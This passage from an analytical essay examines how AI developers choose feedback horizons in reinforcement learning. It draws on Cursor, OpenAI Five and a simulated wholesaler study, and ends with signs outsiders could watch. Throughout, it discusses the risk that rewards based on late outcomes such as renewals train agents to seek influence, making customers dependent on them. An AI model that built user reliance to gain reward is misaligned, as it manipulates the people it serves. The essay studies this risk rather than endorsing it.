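Cursor expects to wait longer for feedback in the future. Jackson and colleagues predict that agents will work in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would judge a complete result instead of a single edit. In the Sequoia interview, Cassano says Cursor is currently shortening the time between updates to make training more stable, but will have to lengthen it again as the model's horizon grows.

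Developers have also tended to drop horizon limits that cost performance. Most language-model training already uses γ = 1, and VC-PPO and *VAPO* relaxed the short windows that had hurt training on long answers. An older example shows a developer lengthening the horizon in stages. OpenAI Five learned to play Dota 2, a team video game in which a match lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 of the agent's steps. During one training run, OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997:

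| γ | Delay at which a reward's weight halves | Effective horizon | Break-even delay if the payoff is ten times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 46 seconds | 67 seconds | 2.6 minutes |
| 0.9997 | 5 minutes | 7.4 minutes | 17 minutes |

A player who gives up a small reward to prepare for a fight ten minutes later would lose credit at the first setting and gain credit at the second.

In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of the horizon directly. They took a skilled agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continued its training with different horizons. Agents trained with longer horizons won more often against the original, up to the longest horizons tested (6 to 12 minutes), but each further increase helped less.

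The agent's style changed during the main training run too. At first it tended to choose large group fights over gathering resources for later. Later versions concentrated resources in their strongest characters and gathered more when they were behind. This looks like slow-payoff behavior emerging, but the longer horizon may not have caused it, because the agent was also becoming more skilled and the developers were changing the game and the model.

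More data also favors longer horizons. Jackson and colleagues describe the use of coding models growing by a factor of 10 to 100. Under the rule that Hu and colleagues derived for learning from fixed records, the best horizon grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so it would become 3 to 10 times as long. If the best horizon today were one hour, it would grow to between 3 and 10 hours, and reaching six weeks would take about a million times as much data. The rule is too simple for a live product, but it suggests that more data alone won't lengthen the best horizon from hours to weeks.

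### The cost of waiting

OpenAI Five also shows why a developer might avoid waiting for late outcomes. Early in the project, the system collected whole games before training on them. By then the data could be several hours old, and the model had been updated thousands of times. Berner and colleagues report that the gradients from this data were "often useless or destructive." In a later test, data from about eight model versions earlier slowed learning significantly.

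A company that waited six weeks for each outcome would face the same choice. It could update its model only every six weeks and improve it more slowly, or keep updating every five hours and learn from conversations with a model 200 versions old. It could correct for the age of the data by reweighting each action, as YouTube's recommender does, but this adds noise when the old and new models differ a lot.

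OpenAI solved this by training on short pieces of each game. The final system sent data every 256 steps, or about 34 seconds of play, and used λ = 0.95, so observed rewards dominated the advantage for less than 3 seconds. Credit for events minutes later came almost entirely through the critic, so training could proceed before they happened.

Relying on a critic was easier in Dota 2 than it would be for an office assistant. At every step, the network received about 16,000 values describing the state of the game, and the developers could run as many games as they had money for. An office assistant's critic would have far less information, especially about people's habits.

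Waiting also adds noise. Suppose an assistant's behavior in the first week raises the share of customers who stay through week seven from 80% to 81%. The company would need about 12,600 customers in each of two groups for the difference to reach two standard errors. Popular consumer products have that many customers, but a firm that sells to a few thousand offices doesn't. Even with enough customers, the comparison measures the combined effect of everything the assistant did that week, so it doesn't identify which action helped.

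The product and its users change in the meantime. By week seven, the model may no longer use the files prepared in week one, so the early work receives no reward. New staff, a price increase or a better competitor can also change the rating for reasons unrelated to the assistant.

Some developers may prefer short horizons for reasons unrelated to noise. Users want quick answers, and Cursor counted lower latency as an improvement. Unrequested preparation slows the current task, so a company that rewards speed further reduces the immediate reward for preparing. Privacy rules or contracts may prevent a company from linking a customer's records over many weeks. Regulators or safety teams could also object to training on distant outcomes, for the reasons that motivated MONA.

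A company with a good surrogate for renewals could keep updating its model every five hours without a long window, though the surrogate might still reward building reliance. Meta's experience suggests that good surrogates are hard to find, so companies have a reason to keep checking the late outcome.

### Simulating the delay

A developer can simulate delayed outcomes instead of waiting months for them. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) describes a simulated produce wholesaler in which an agent does the buying for 90 days. In some versions, customers who receive incomplete deliveries order less over the following weeks. The agent can prevent this by buying emergency stock at about 2.5 times the wholesale price, which costs money now but preserves later orders.

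Current models handle this badly. Only 3 of 16 leading models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule. The models wrote down the connection between missed deliveries and falling orders in 21.4% of the 323 simulated quarters where customers reacted to shortfalls. They both wrote it down and protected every customer within three days in only 3.7% of those quarters.

Bansal and colleagues then trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on late outcomes. They restored the simulation to a morning between days 60 and 85 and ran it four times to the end of the quarter. A run earned a reward of 1 if its profit for the quarter beat that of an earlier run from the same morning, and 0 otherwise. Every token in a run received the same credit, so a decision could get credit for profits up to 30 simulated days later without a discount. All runs from one morning shared the same history and random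 events, which removed much of the noise that real customers would add.

After four updates, the researchers tested the model on a business it hadn't seen. It withdrew protection from customers 1.0 times per quarter, compared with 5.8 times before training, and the share of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%. Profit rose by an estimated $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the gain may be due to chance. The test instructions told both versions to protect all customers from the first day. Training therefore helped the model stick to a slow-payoff policy it had been given, but the experiment doesn't show that the model could have discovered the policy by itself.

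In an earlier attempt with a short horizon, the researchers trained for daily measures of good restocking. Those measures improved, but profit over the 90 days fell.

The method depends on the accuracy of the simulation. Jackson and colleagues say that simulating a programmer's computer is much easier than simulating the programmer. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes an attempt to learn a realistic simulation of users from data. Starting from 636 million events on a content platform, it trains a language model to predict whether a person with a given history will like, share or comment on the next item. Predicting the next reaction is very different from predicting whether an office will depend on an assistant in seven weeks, and small errors could add up over a long simulation.

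### Longer tasks and longer tracking

People who say that horizons are getting longer may mean that the agent works on each task for longer before it receives a reward, or that the developer keeps tracking consequences after the task is finished. Longer tasks don't imply longer tracking afterward.

Tasks are getting longer. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, says that a single attempt can now span hundreds of thousands of tokens. According to Cassano, Cursor also trains the model to summarize its work so that it can continue for millions of tokens. If an agent requests access to a database in the first hour and uses it in the eighth, the final reward can reinforce the request.

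But longer tasks also make it harder to tell which action led to the result, and Cursor has responded partly with more immediate feedback. If Composer 2.5 calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training system inserts a hint at that point and trains the model on it, much as Wang and colleagues do with users' corrections. This correction applies to one turn and doesn't depend on how the task ends. Cursor still uses a reward for the whole attempt as well.

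How long outcomes are tracked after a task matters more for influence-seeking than how long the task takes. If scoring stops at delivery, an agent that spends a week on a report gets no credit for making the customer dependent on the agent. But a company can reinforce influence-seeking in a five-minute conversation by adding the customer's renewal six months later to the reward.

The distinction weakens when an agent has a continuing job. In the wholesale simulation, keeping customers loyal is part of the task, and the final profit rewards it. Bansal and colleagues subtract an estimate of orders lost during the 28 days after the quarter, so that the agent can't profit by neglecting customers near the end. A company that trained an agent this way to run a real business would track customer relationships over months as part of the task, because the task wouldn't end.

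### What will probably happen, and how to tell

Training on longer tasks will almost certainly continue, because customers want agents that can do more without supervision. Feedback windows for live products will probably grow from an hour to several hours or days as those agents take longer to finish their tasks.

Tracking outcomes over weeks will probably come later and less directly, because companies can already use A/B tests to choose between versions and surrogates to train toward retention without waiting for it. Both are easier than attaching each late outcome to thousands of earlier actions. Direct training on outcomes over weeks seems most likely to begin with agents that do one continuing job for one customer, where the records are already connected and the company can measure a result such as profit. Better simulators or critics could make this happen sooner. A few failures like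 Meta's goodbyes could make developers more cautious about training on user behavior at all.

Developers could disclose several facts that would show which way practice is moving:

| What to look for | Sign of longer tracking | Sign of continued short windows |
|---|---|---|
| The latest event that can change a reward | A renewal or rating weeks after the task | The next message or the end of the task |
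| What receives the score | A customer account or a long project | A response or a conversation |
| Use of retention data | A training reward, or something a critic learns to predict | A check on finished models |
| Treatment of old conversations | New methods for learning from earlier versions' data | Discarding data after a few updates |
| A/B tests | Customers keep one version for months | Tests end after a few days |
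| Safety policies | No limit on which late outcomes can affect training | A stated maximum delay, or approval without outcomes |

The time between updates is a less reliable sign of the horizon. Cassano expects it to grow with the horizon, but OpenAI Five updated about once a minute while learning from rewards many minutes away.

Outsiders could also compare how successive versions of an assistant treat new customers. If newer versions do more unrequested setup work, and their first-week ratings fall but their later ratings rise by more, something in the company's process is favoring slow payoffs. Version selection or the model's own planning could produce the same pattern, so outsiders would need the company's records of which outcomes counted toward which actions to show that longer training windows caused it.
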